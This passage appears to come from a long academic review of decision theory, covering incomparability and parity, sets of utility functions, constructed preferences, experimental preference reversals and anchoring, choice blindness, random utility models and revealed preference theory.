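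She also describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The members feel that their evidence supports "neither", not that they lack evidence. It is fair to ask someone who believes in a hidden ranking why careful people so often make this mistake, but this doesn't refute the belief, since people are often wrong about how precise their own judgments are. The coffee case is stronger, though many people would say they like both drinks about the same.

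The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases come from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (2009), Broome asks whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, and he thinks the question has no determinate answer. On this view, the claim that nursing is better for Ana is neither true nor false.

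Broome's main argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Roughly, if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A *is* better than B. Suppose the nursing salary rises again and passes through a zone where it is plainly false that either job is better. The top edge of that zone should be blurred, because nobody thinks an exact dollar amount marks it. At a blurred edge, it would be false that the cello is better and not quite false that nursing is. But by the principle, nursing would then be better, so the zone can't have a blurred edge. Since the edges surely are blurred, Broome concludes that there is no such zone and that the whole middle range is vague.

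Critics have mostly attacked the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that it leads to a contradiction if anything is a borderline case of anything, so it is either false or empty. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) also finds the principle dubious. In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome offers two arguments for his view and says that neither is conclusive. He adds that the puzzle isn't special to values, because it can also seem that neither of two colours is redder and that they aren't equally red.

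But Broome can challenge the small-improvement argument without a conclusive argument of his own. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that our reluctance to say that the raise makes nursing better is as consistent with vagueness as with incomparability. Premise 3 says that Ana does *not* prefer nursing with the raise. If it is merely unsettled whether she does, the argument can't rely on that premise.

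### Incomparability or parity

Raz takes the premises at face value. He holds that the lawyer's career is neither better nor worse than the clarinettist's, and that the two are not equally good, so nothing more can be said about how they compare.

Chang accepts all three denials but thinks a fourth relation can still hold, which she calls being on a par. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and supposes that neither was and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. Chang finds it hard to believe that a slight improvement in one respect could make two such different artists incomparable when they were comparable before. If it can't, Mozart must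 be comparable with each better sculptor in turn, up to Michelangelo.

Chang's argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that it fails in the same way, because it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang had anticipated part of this objection and replied that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't come in degrees, though she conceded that this may not settle the matter.

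Chang's better reply is that we can settle a borderline case of a vague word arbitrarily, but not a hard comparison of values. If we had to sort a borderline man into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile with nothing at stake, we could toss a coin, and two people whose coins fell differently wouldn't really disagree. But two people who differ over whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people happy do disagree, and each can offer reasons. In Ana's case, a coin could settle whether a flat forty minutes away counts as "near" her parents, but it doesn't seem able to settle which life would be better. Someone who thinks the moral case is also vague could answer that value words have a special kind of vagueness, whose borderline cases always leave something to argue about. Chang says we would then need an account of this new kind, which seems right.

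Chang limits her argument to cases in which we can balance the considerations against each other. Suppose instead that we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, and we call an outcome better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the numbers stand for your well-being and mine, we can't rank (10, 9) against (9, 10). But raising your well-being in the second outcome by one unit gives (10, 10), which is better than the first, so here a small change does make incomparable outcomes comparable.

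So whether Ana's jobs are on a par or incomparable may depend on how she thinks about art and loyalty. Chang's argument applies if she weighs them, however roughly, but not if she thinks her parents have a claim on her that can't be weighed against music at all. Nobody could tell from her hesitation which of these is true.

### Refusing to trade

People sometimes refuse to compare two things at all. Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that part of being a spouse or a friend is believing that companionship and money aren't the kind of things one exchanges. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than any sum. If it were, anyone who put money first would be acting against reason, but Raz thinks such a person has only chosen a life that rules out this sort of companionship. Chang objects that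 this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions someone has adopted.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that we value different things in different ways, and that a comparison of their overall worth is neither true nor false if it would serve no practical purpose. Suppose you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks a decent person would ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend, and would never calculate which of them is worth more. Chang replies that sometimes we do have to compare such goods, and that two things can be comparable without both having some amount of the same property. Ana's case supports the first point, because she has to choose between two things that she values in different ways.

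The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when someone else makes such a comparison. In an experiment published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for an operation that would save a boy's life. Depending on the version, the alternative was to keep about a million dollars for the hospital's other needs or to save a different child. The researchers also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or agonised over it. Participants thought better of him for taking a long time to choose between two children. When the alternative was to keep the money, they condemned him for keeping it, and they thought worse of him for hesitating even if he saved the boy.

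Tetlock calls an exchange of this kind a taboo trade-off. His results are good evidence that many people regard the weighing itself as wrong, as Raz would expect, but poor evidence that no one can do it, since every hospital with a budget makes such decisions, if less openly. The taboo can also weaken when the trade-off is described differently. In other work, Tetlock found that some opponents of a market in human organs softened their opposition when asked to suppose that it would save lives that could not be saved otherwise and that the poor would get help to pay.

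A modeller can easily represent the spouse's refusal by treating a month apart for work and a month apart in return for a bribe as different outcomes, and giving the second a very low utility. But this relies on the same freedom to redescribe outcomes that threatened to make the axioms fit any choice. It also treats a refusal to set a price as a very high price.

### When one number is not enough

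Another way to model a refusal is to give one value absolute priority over the other. Suppose Ana always prefers the job that gives her more time with her parents, and compares salaries only to break ties. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The ordering is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it if time and salary can each take any value in a range.

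To see why, let (t, 0) be a job that leaves her t hours a week for her parents and pays the lowest salary, and let (t, 1) be one that leaves her the same hours and pays the highest salary. Suppose a utility function u existed.

- For every t, Ana prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), so there is a gap between u(t, 0) and u(t, 1). Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction, so we can pick one for each t.
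- If s is greater than t, she prefers even (s, 0) to (t, 1). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for t, and the two fractions are different.
- So every possible value of t has a fraction of its own.

This is impossible because a continuous range contains more numbers than there are fractions. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains every number in a continuous range.

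If Ana counted her time only in whole hours, t, and her salary, m, ran from 0 to 1, the formula t + m/2 would represent her ordering. But if she ranked gambles first by the average time they gave her, she would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing an hour, whatever the salary, and no expected utility function could reproduce that.

We can still represent her ordering exactly by writing down two numbers for each job, comparing time with her parents first and using money only to break ties. The better objection is that this model describes hardly anyone. A person who always put time with her parents ahead of money would give up half her salary for one extra minute with them a year. Most people who would never sell a month of their marriage still spend days away from their spouses on business trips.

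### Sets of utility functions

Ana's original problem was different because she had no ranking of the two jobs. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and showed that one utility function can still agree with every preference a person has. But because that function gives every option a number, it can't show which pairs the person has left unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can show this. If Ana's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of functions for which she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

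Suppose two functions are enough for Ana, one leaning towards her music and the other towards her parents.

| Option | Leaning towards music | Leaning towards parents |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 9 | 3 |
| Nursing | 3 | 9 |
| Nursing with a raise | 3.1 | 9.1 |

Both functions rank nursing with the raise above nursing without it, so she prefers nursing with the raise. They rank the cello and nursing in opposite orders, with or without the raise, so she prefers neither. All the premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true of her. So is its conclusion that she isn't indifferent between the two, because indifference would require a tie on both functions. If the argument is sound, it rules out a single scale, but not a slightly richer model with two functions.

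The model can also do more than describe Ana as undecided. Suppose she thinks the first function should get between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. At 60 per cent, the cello scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 and nursing scores 5.4. A raise worth more than 1.2 points would therefore put nursing ahead at every weight she accepts. We could test this by offering her larger and larger raises.

One richer structure that doesn't work gives each job an interval instead of a number, and counts one job as better only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Suppose a small raise makes each job better than it was, but not better than the other job at its ordinary pay. Then the bottom of "nursing with a raise" is no higher than the top of "cello", which is below the bottom of "cello with a raise". That, in turn, is no higher than the top of "nursing", which is below the bottom of "nursing with a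 raise". The bottom of "nursing with a raise" would therefore have to be below itself, which is impossible. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also argues, with a proof, that intervals can't represent items that are on a par.

Sets of functions also give a definite answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A coin toss puts the cello post in one of two envelopes and the nursing job in the other. The first envelope comes with a small raise, whichever job is in it. Its average score is (9.1 + 3.1)/2 = 6.1 on both functions, and the other envelope's is 6, so Ana should take the first, and Hare agrees. Yet she knows that however the coin lands, she won't prefer the job in her envelope to the other job. Someone who finds this troubling has a reason to doubt the independence axiom, and so to doubt this model too.

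Researchers have begun to fit such models to data. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulate a person with two hidden utility functions who may keep more than one option when she can't choose. For example, she keeps both of two options that score (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88), because each scores higher on one of the functions. From 100 of her choices among 60 options, their program recovered two functions that would lead to the same choices. Because the simulated person was designed to fit the model, this result shows that the method works but doesn't show whether real people choose this way.

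Benavoli and colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems that learn what people want need models of this kind. Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them decline. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may pick differently on different days, and the researchers prove that her choices will then appear irrational under a system that assumes a complete ranking. They also want an instruction to shut down to take lexicographic priority over a system's other tasks. Utilities like these, in which one consideration counts infinitely more than another, are called "non-Archimedean".

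### Choosing without a ranking

Economists have a practical reason to want complete preferences. Suppose Ana takes the cello post. She then swaps it for a nursing job with slightly lower pay, since she doesn't prefer the cello, and swaps that for a cello post slightly worse than the first. Finally she pays a fee to get her first job back. She now has the same job and less money, though no swap went against her preferences.

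Broome answers that someone who chooses nursing over the cello has also chosen it over every worse cello post, and should stick to that unless she is ready to disown her earlier choice. A modeller can add the rule that Ana never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up. This blocks the second swap, but the model must then record what she has turned down, because her next choice depends on that as well as on the options in front of her.

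The set of functions does not explain why Ana has no preference. If "better" is vague, each function can be treated as one way of making it precise. If she doesn't know her own ranking, one function in the set is the true one. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either, in which case each function could represent a permissible preference. He distinguishes fifteen possible relations between two options, compared with Chang's four. Chang objects that partial orderings, which record only which options are better than which, leave out too much about how people can regard a choice. Her objection is fair, but Rabinowicz's proposal is also formal, and it draws some of the distinctions she wants.

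These distinctions matter most when Ana asks for advice. If she only needs a job that is no worse than the other, she can take either. Chang holds that a choice is justified only if the options stand in some positive relation. On this view, Ana could choose with good reason between jobs that are on a par, but not between incomparable ones. The scores are (9, 3) and (3, 9) in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

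## Whether preferences exist before they are asked for

A single utility function and a set of several functions both describe preferences that Ana already has before the modeller asks about them. Many psychologists doubt that people usually have such preferences. They think people often work out what they prefer while answering a question, using whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

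The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People's answers shift with the way someone asks, even when the options stay the same.
2. No way of asking has a better claim than the others to show what a person really prefers.
3. So before anyone asked, there was no single preference to find.

If this is right, a modeller who asks Ana about her two jobs partly creates the preference she then records.

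### Choosing a bet and pricing it

One bet is safe, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other is a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students 12 pairs like this and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

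A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. This is known as a preference reversal. These figures cover the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic report in detail, and the other six gave almost identical results.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain why students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Their model assumed that each student had one true preference and misreported it at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The best-fitting version predicted equal numbers of reversals in each direction. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in only 3.1 per cent. Students rated their preferences just as strong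 when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so they probably weren't indifferent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use one method to price a bet and another to choose between bets. Someone setting a price starts from the prize, because it is already in dollars, and then doesn't lower it enough to allow for the odds. Someone choosing has no such starting point. A further experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, supports this. Students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses didn't affect which bet they priced higher. The relative size of the prizes affected how they priced the bets but not which ones they chose.

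The students in that experiment named buying prices and reversed their preferences less often. Reversals were most common with selling prices, where utility theory permits none. The theory permits some with buying prices, because someone who has paid for a bet has less money when she plays it.

Real money and careful instructions didn't remove the effect either. Fourteen students played their bets on a roulette wheel after going through the choices and prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six reversed every time they chose a safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after he showed them how he could trade the bets with them in a cycle and collect points on every round. The other two refused to change and insisted their answers reflected their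 true feelings.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the reversals came from poor experimental design. They failed, and Collins and James (2015) describe the reversals as robust to all of Grether and Plott's variations. Grether and Plott even found more reversals when they paid people according to their answers, though later work has questioned the measure behind that comparison. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among casino gamblers, including with bets that lose money on average.

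So the first premise is true of these bets. But the bets in each pair were chosen to have nearly equal average payoffs, and people would be unlikely to reverse their preference between a bet worth $4 and one worth $400.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether an obviously irrelevant number could change how much people valued products. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay. A number that shifts later answers towards itself in this way is called an anchor.

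Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard and $26 for a trackball, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16 and $9. So students with high numbers would pay more for the trackball than students with low numbers would pay for the keyboard. Yet over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, even though the amounts they offered depended heavily on an irrelevant number.

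Ariely and colleagues propose that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might refuse to pay more than $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and be glad to pay less than $5, but have no settled view about prices in between. If the first price she considers is $25, she may say yes for no particular reason. She then remembers this decision and makes later ones consistent with it, so she will pay $25 for a better bottle. Her choices could satisfy every axiom of utility theory from then on. On this account, consistent choices are poor evidence that someone had a preference before she started choosing, and a utility function inferred from them may reflect an arbitrary first decision.

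The experiment has not replicated very well. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with simple lotteries. Ariely and colleagues had also asked people what payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment in 2014, they found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Anchors may still move valuations in some settings, but the threefold differences in the original study are a bad guide to how arbitrary prices usually are.

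### Defending a choice one did not make

In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how well people know their own choices. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials he first used a card trick to swap it for the other one.

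Participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In a later survey about moral principles, they secretly reversed the meaning of some statements people had already rated, and many respondents then defended the opposite of their original opinion.

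These results are strong evidence against relying on people's explanations of their choices, but it is less clear that they count against prior preferences. Someone may have preferred the first face at the time and then forgotten which of two similar strangers she picked. Almost everyone would notice a switch in a more important choice, such as whom they married or which country they took a job in. A follow-up study is a bigger problem for the view that preferences exist beforehand, because people who had accepted a switched photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. They seem to have treated the switched choice as evidence of their own taste.

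### Circles that may not be circular

Utility functions require transitive preferences, and the most famous evidence against transitivity comes from Amos Tversky. In 1969 he offered people gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. He selected eight people who seemed prone to intransitive choices and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Most of them usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, where the difference in chances was hard to see. But the same people usually chose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, where the difference was plain.

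In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data, along with data from more than 20 other studies. They objected to counting which gamble someone usually chose. Suppose a person's ranking is always transitive but varies. She ranks A over B over C a third of the time, B over C over A a third of the time, and C over A over B a third of the time. She will then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often. Her usual choices form a cycle, even though each one followed a transitive ranking.

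The idea that people choose by a transitive ranking that varies can be tested, because such a ranking cannot produce every pattern of choices. For instance, if someone chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80 per cent of the time each, the rates would add up to 2.4. A varying ranking can't produce this pattern, because at any moment it satisfies at most two of the three preferences, which limits the total to 2. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most of the data they examined were compatible with transitive preferences.

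This is a good defence of transitivity, but a modeller who accepts it has to give up the idea that Ana has a single ranking. If her ranking changes from one moment to the next, the modeller can only find out which rankings she has and how often she has each.

### The same question ten times

All of the experiments so far changed something between one answer and the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, changed only the order of the information. Participants read about two imaginary patients who needed a kidney and decided which should get the only one available. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up in every session.

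One of these pairs divided people almost evenly. The first patient had one elderly dependant, had waited five years and was underweight. With the transplant, he would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week. The second had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese, but would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week.

The larger of two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On the three disputed pairs, participants gave their own most common answer between 86 and 88 per cent of the time, compared with an average of over 99 per cent on three easy pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

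Stability of 86 per cent is lower than it sounds. Boerstler and colleagues measure how often someone chose the patient she chose more often overall, so a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59 per cent. At 86 per cent, two of a person's answers picked at random would disagree about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24). A survey that asks each question once can't detect this inconsistency.

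On the pair described above, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when the weights researchers had estimated from their choices gave the two patients nearly equal scores, which suggests they found these cases close.

Some of the changes might also be changes of mind. Someone who favours the first patient in five sessions, reconsiders, and favours the second in the next five gets a stability score of 50 per cent, the same as someone who alternates. The order of their answers would distinguish the two. Averaging the answers would be right for the person who alternates, but would misrepresent the other person's present view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this distinction in a larger group, 404 people who judged kidney patients in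 at least three sessions.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. The difference seems small, and the researchers conclude that people change how they decide from session to session.

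Two features of the comparison weaken that conclusion. First, sixty answers are few for fitting a model. When the researchers simulated participants who always applied one fixed rule, models of their separate sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time. The simulated participants also never made mistakes, whereas a real person might make some even if their weights stayed the same, which could account for some or all of the remaining gap. Second, the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so they had more data than the single-session models.

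Whatever the cause, a hospital that fitted a model to one person's answers from Monday would reach a different verdict on about one pair in five than if it had used her answers from Thursday. Asking only easy questions wouldn't solve this, because the close cases reveal most about how she trades one consideration against another, and her answers to those are the least stable. The participants were mostly Americans with nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might give more stable answers.

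### Noise around a stable utility

Economists have a standard way to model wavering. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, but whenever someone chooses, a random amount is added to or subtracted from it, and she takes whichever option comes out higher. If the random amounts follow a certain bell-like distribution, the chance that she chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

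This is the logit model. When the utilities are equal, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 1/2. A gap of 1 between the utilities gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time has a gap of about 1.8. Boerstler and colleagues used a version of this formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to factors such as waiting time and years of life.

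The model explains why people often waver on close cases and rarely on easy ones. It also makes testable predictions. If a person chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and she should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. A rate of 60 per cent over enough trials would refute the model.

On this view, inconsistency is useful. If someone always chose A, we would learn only that she prefers it, but if she sometimes chooses otherwise, we can estimate how strongly she prefers A from how often she does so. However, this strength is measured relative to the noise in her choices. If Ana is tired and her answers become twice as noisy, a choice rate of 73 per cent falls to 62 per cent, and a modeller who didn't know she was tired would conclude that her preference had weakened by half.

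The model can't explain preference reversals, because random errors don't systematically favour the safe bet in choices and the long shot in prices. The title of Collins and James's paper attributes reversals to both the way people respond and random choice. A modeller could follow them and let the utilities depend on whether someone is choosing or pricing. That might fit the data well, but the modeller would be conceding most of what believers in constructed preferences claim.

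### Whether practice reveals a preference

Plott returned to the problem in 1996 with what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He suggested that people act on impulse when a decision is unfamiliar, but that with practice, feedback and something at stake, they come to act on a settled preference they had all along. If he is right, the second premise of the argument is false, because people's answers are better evidence of what they prefer once they have experience.

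Some evidence supports this. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect decisions inside and outside markets, and Collins and James credit these factors with making reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally often in both directions, as expected if they are only noise.

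However, Ariely and colleagues also expect people to become consistent, because people remember their earlier decisions and stick to them. If practice uncovers a preference, people who start from different anchors should converge on the same price, but if it only makes them stick to their first answer, their prices should stay apart. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with the unpleasant noise did not weaken the anchor's influence. But others have struggled to reproduce that influence, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that practice uncovers a preference.

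People also can't practice many of the decisions they care about most. Unlike traders, who can sell the same bet fifty times, Ana can't spend a year abroad over and over, getting feedback each time, before she decides.

People can have preferences before they are asked, even if no way of asking is privileged. The wine buyer who would pay any price up to $5 but never more than $30 has a preference that no anchor creates. An anchor can only change her answers between those prices. The easy kidney cases and the order of the keyboard and the trackball are similar. The evidence therefore shows more convincingly that people lack *precise* preferences than that they lack any. A modeller could represent the preferences that existed beforehand with a range of prices, or with a set of utility functions like Ana's, and leave the rest open. This won't work if the edges of the range also shift a lot with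 the way someone asks, but researchers can test whether they do.

### Recovering the "true" preference

Many economists have responded to this by trying to correct for distortions in people's choices. If psychological quirks distort what people choose, we might be able to subtract the distortion and use what remains to judge how well off people are. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. They take the term from Hausman, who defends the approach.

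Sometimes a choice can be identified as a mistake. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Few people would object to calling this a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same thing. In this case, though, price provides a standard that doesn't depend on the customer's opinion.

Infante and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Some students said at what prices they would choose a mug rather than money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a bad reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high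 or $3.12 is too low. The Allais choices raise the same difficulty, since the combination is inconsistent with expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of the two choices to change.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the word "nudge" famous, want to help people become better off by their own standards. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In an earlier paper, however, they wrote that the true preferences of cafeteria customers who choose whatever food is displayed most prominently "do not formally exist".

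According to Infante and colleagues, this criterion treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists try to work out what the agent inside would choose, but they assume that it reasons its way to consistent preferences without explaining its psychology. A student with unlimited attention might still mind losing a mug more than she would enjoy gaining one, and we can't tell from her reasoning which price she ought to have given.

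Hausman questioned whether purified preferences lack a psychological basis. In their reply, *On the Econ within*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to do without the inner agent by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, we can ask which preferences would fit with the rest of what the student thinks and wants, without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her.

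This is an improvement, because people sometimes revise a preference when they see that it clashes with their others, as most of the students in the roulette experiment eventually did. But there can be several ways to resolve the clash. A student would be coherent if she always valued the mug at $3.12, or if she always valued it at $7.12. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an "impossibility result" about the approach, built on four axioms. Two of them conflict in the mug case: that what is good for someone should not vary with the context, and that her own choices should determine what is good for her.

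The problem is harder when the context is a mood. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy one. Either choice could be the distorted one, since a worker who has just had lunch may underrate how much she will want chocolate when she is hungry again.

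Suppose Ana leans towards nursing on Sundays, after visiting her parents, and towards the cello on Thursdays, after rehearsal. An economist who corrected for the effect of the visit would get a different "true" preference from one who corrected for the effect of the rehearsal. Correcting for both would remove the influence of the two experiences from which she learns most about what the jobs would be like.

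## Inferring wants from behaviour

Asking Ana what she wants can change her answer, so an alternative is to watch what she does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand this way, because economists can observe purchases but not utility. He reasoned that someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first.

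### Purchases that contradict each other

It takes two purchases to refute this idea. Suppose a customer spends her full budget of $10 a week at a café. In the first week, coffees cost $2 and rolls cost $1, and she buys 4 coffees and 2 rolls. In the second week, the prices swap, and she buys 2 coffees and 4 rolls.

Each week, the basket she didn't buy would have cost only $8. In the first week, she could have had 2 coffees and 4 rolls and spent the remaining $2 on a third coffee. If more is always better, then

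u(4, 2) ≥ u(3, 4) > u(2, 4).

In the second week, she could have had 4 coffees and 2 rolls and spent the remaining $2 on a third roll, so

u(2, 4) ≥ u(4, 3) > u(4, 2).

The shopper's two purchases imply contradictory preferences, so no fixed utility function in which more is better fits both. She may have had a visitor who loves rolls, or her own tastes may have changed.

Under Samuelson's rule, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who buys one basket when she could afford another must never buy the other when she could afford the first. The rule compares only two baskets at a time, so with three or more goods a shopper can obey it and still choose in a longer cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to rule out cycles of any length.

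In 1967 Sydney Afriat solved the problem for a finite list of purchases, which is the data economists actually have. He proved that such a list could come from someone maximising a continuous utility function in which more is better if and only if it contains no circle of revealed preferences with a strict step. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A step is strict if the basket the buyer turned down would have cost less than the one they bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many extensions of Afriat's theorem. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits this line of work with clarifying exactly what the hypothesis of utility maximisation implies about behaviour.

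Purchases that pass the test can still fit more than one utility function. Suppose the customer has $12 instead, and buys 3 coffees and 6 rolls at the first week's prices and 6 coffees and 3 rolls at the second week's. Each basket would have cost $15 in the other week, more than she had, so her choices don't contradict each other. If c is the number of coffees and r the number of rolls, the utility function c × r fits both purchases. So does a function that takes the smaller of 2c + r and c + 2r. But the two functions rank some baskets she hasn't bought differently. The first gives 3 coffees and 4 rolls a score of 12, and 1 coffee and 10 rolls a score of 10, while the second gives them 10 and 12. Watching her shop at more prices would gradually narrow the possibilities.

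### Commitment, manners and belief

In 1977 Amartya Sen objected that people sometimes act from commitment, doing something because they think it right. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger's suffering upsets her also relieves her own distress, but someone who helps purely from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for herself. Her choice is then poor evidence of her welfare, as Ana's would be if she went home purely for her parents' sake. Even economists who make no claims about welfare can't tell from choices alone whether a nurse loves her work or does it out of duty.

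Sen's polite guest causes a different problem. In the simplest version, he takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when there is only one, because he doesn't want to take the last one. His preference between an apple and nothing therefore reverses when a second apple is added. We can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate option, as with Sen's other guest, who left the big apple for his host. But nobody could learn from watching the bowl that what matters to him is whether the apple is the last one.

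Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Ana believes a false rumour that the post abroad has been filled and signs the nursing contract, she will seem to prefer nursing even if she would rather go abroad. An observer who knew what she believed could correct for this. But economists usually infer beliefs from how people bet, and a bet reveals a belief only if we already know what the person wants to win.

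Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks this argument establishes less than critics suppose. In her view, revealed preference theorists need to refer to the mind only when they describe the options. As Ana saw things, she turned down only a chance at a post abroad that had probably gone, and her choice does reveal a preference about that chance. Once we describe the options as she saw them, we can still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices.

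Others object that if "Ana prefers nursing" only means that she chooses it, her preference can't explain her choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends that we instead explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern. This works well for the café customer if one formula covers years of purchases, but much less well for a decision that Ana will make once. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent defences and is surprised that the theory has lasted so long under such criticism.

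Thoma's reply seems right about mistaken beliefs. However, it doesn't help with people who know what their options are and choose badly anyway.

### Three explanations of a late night

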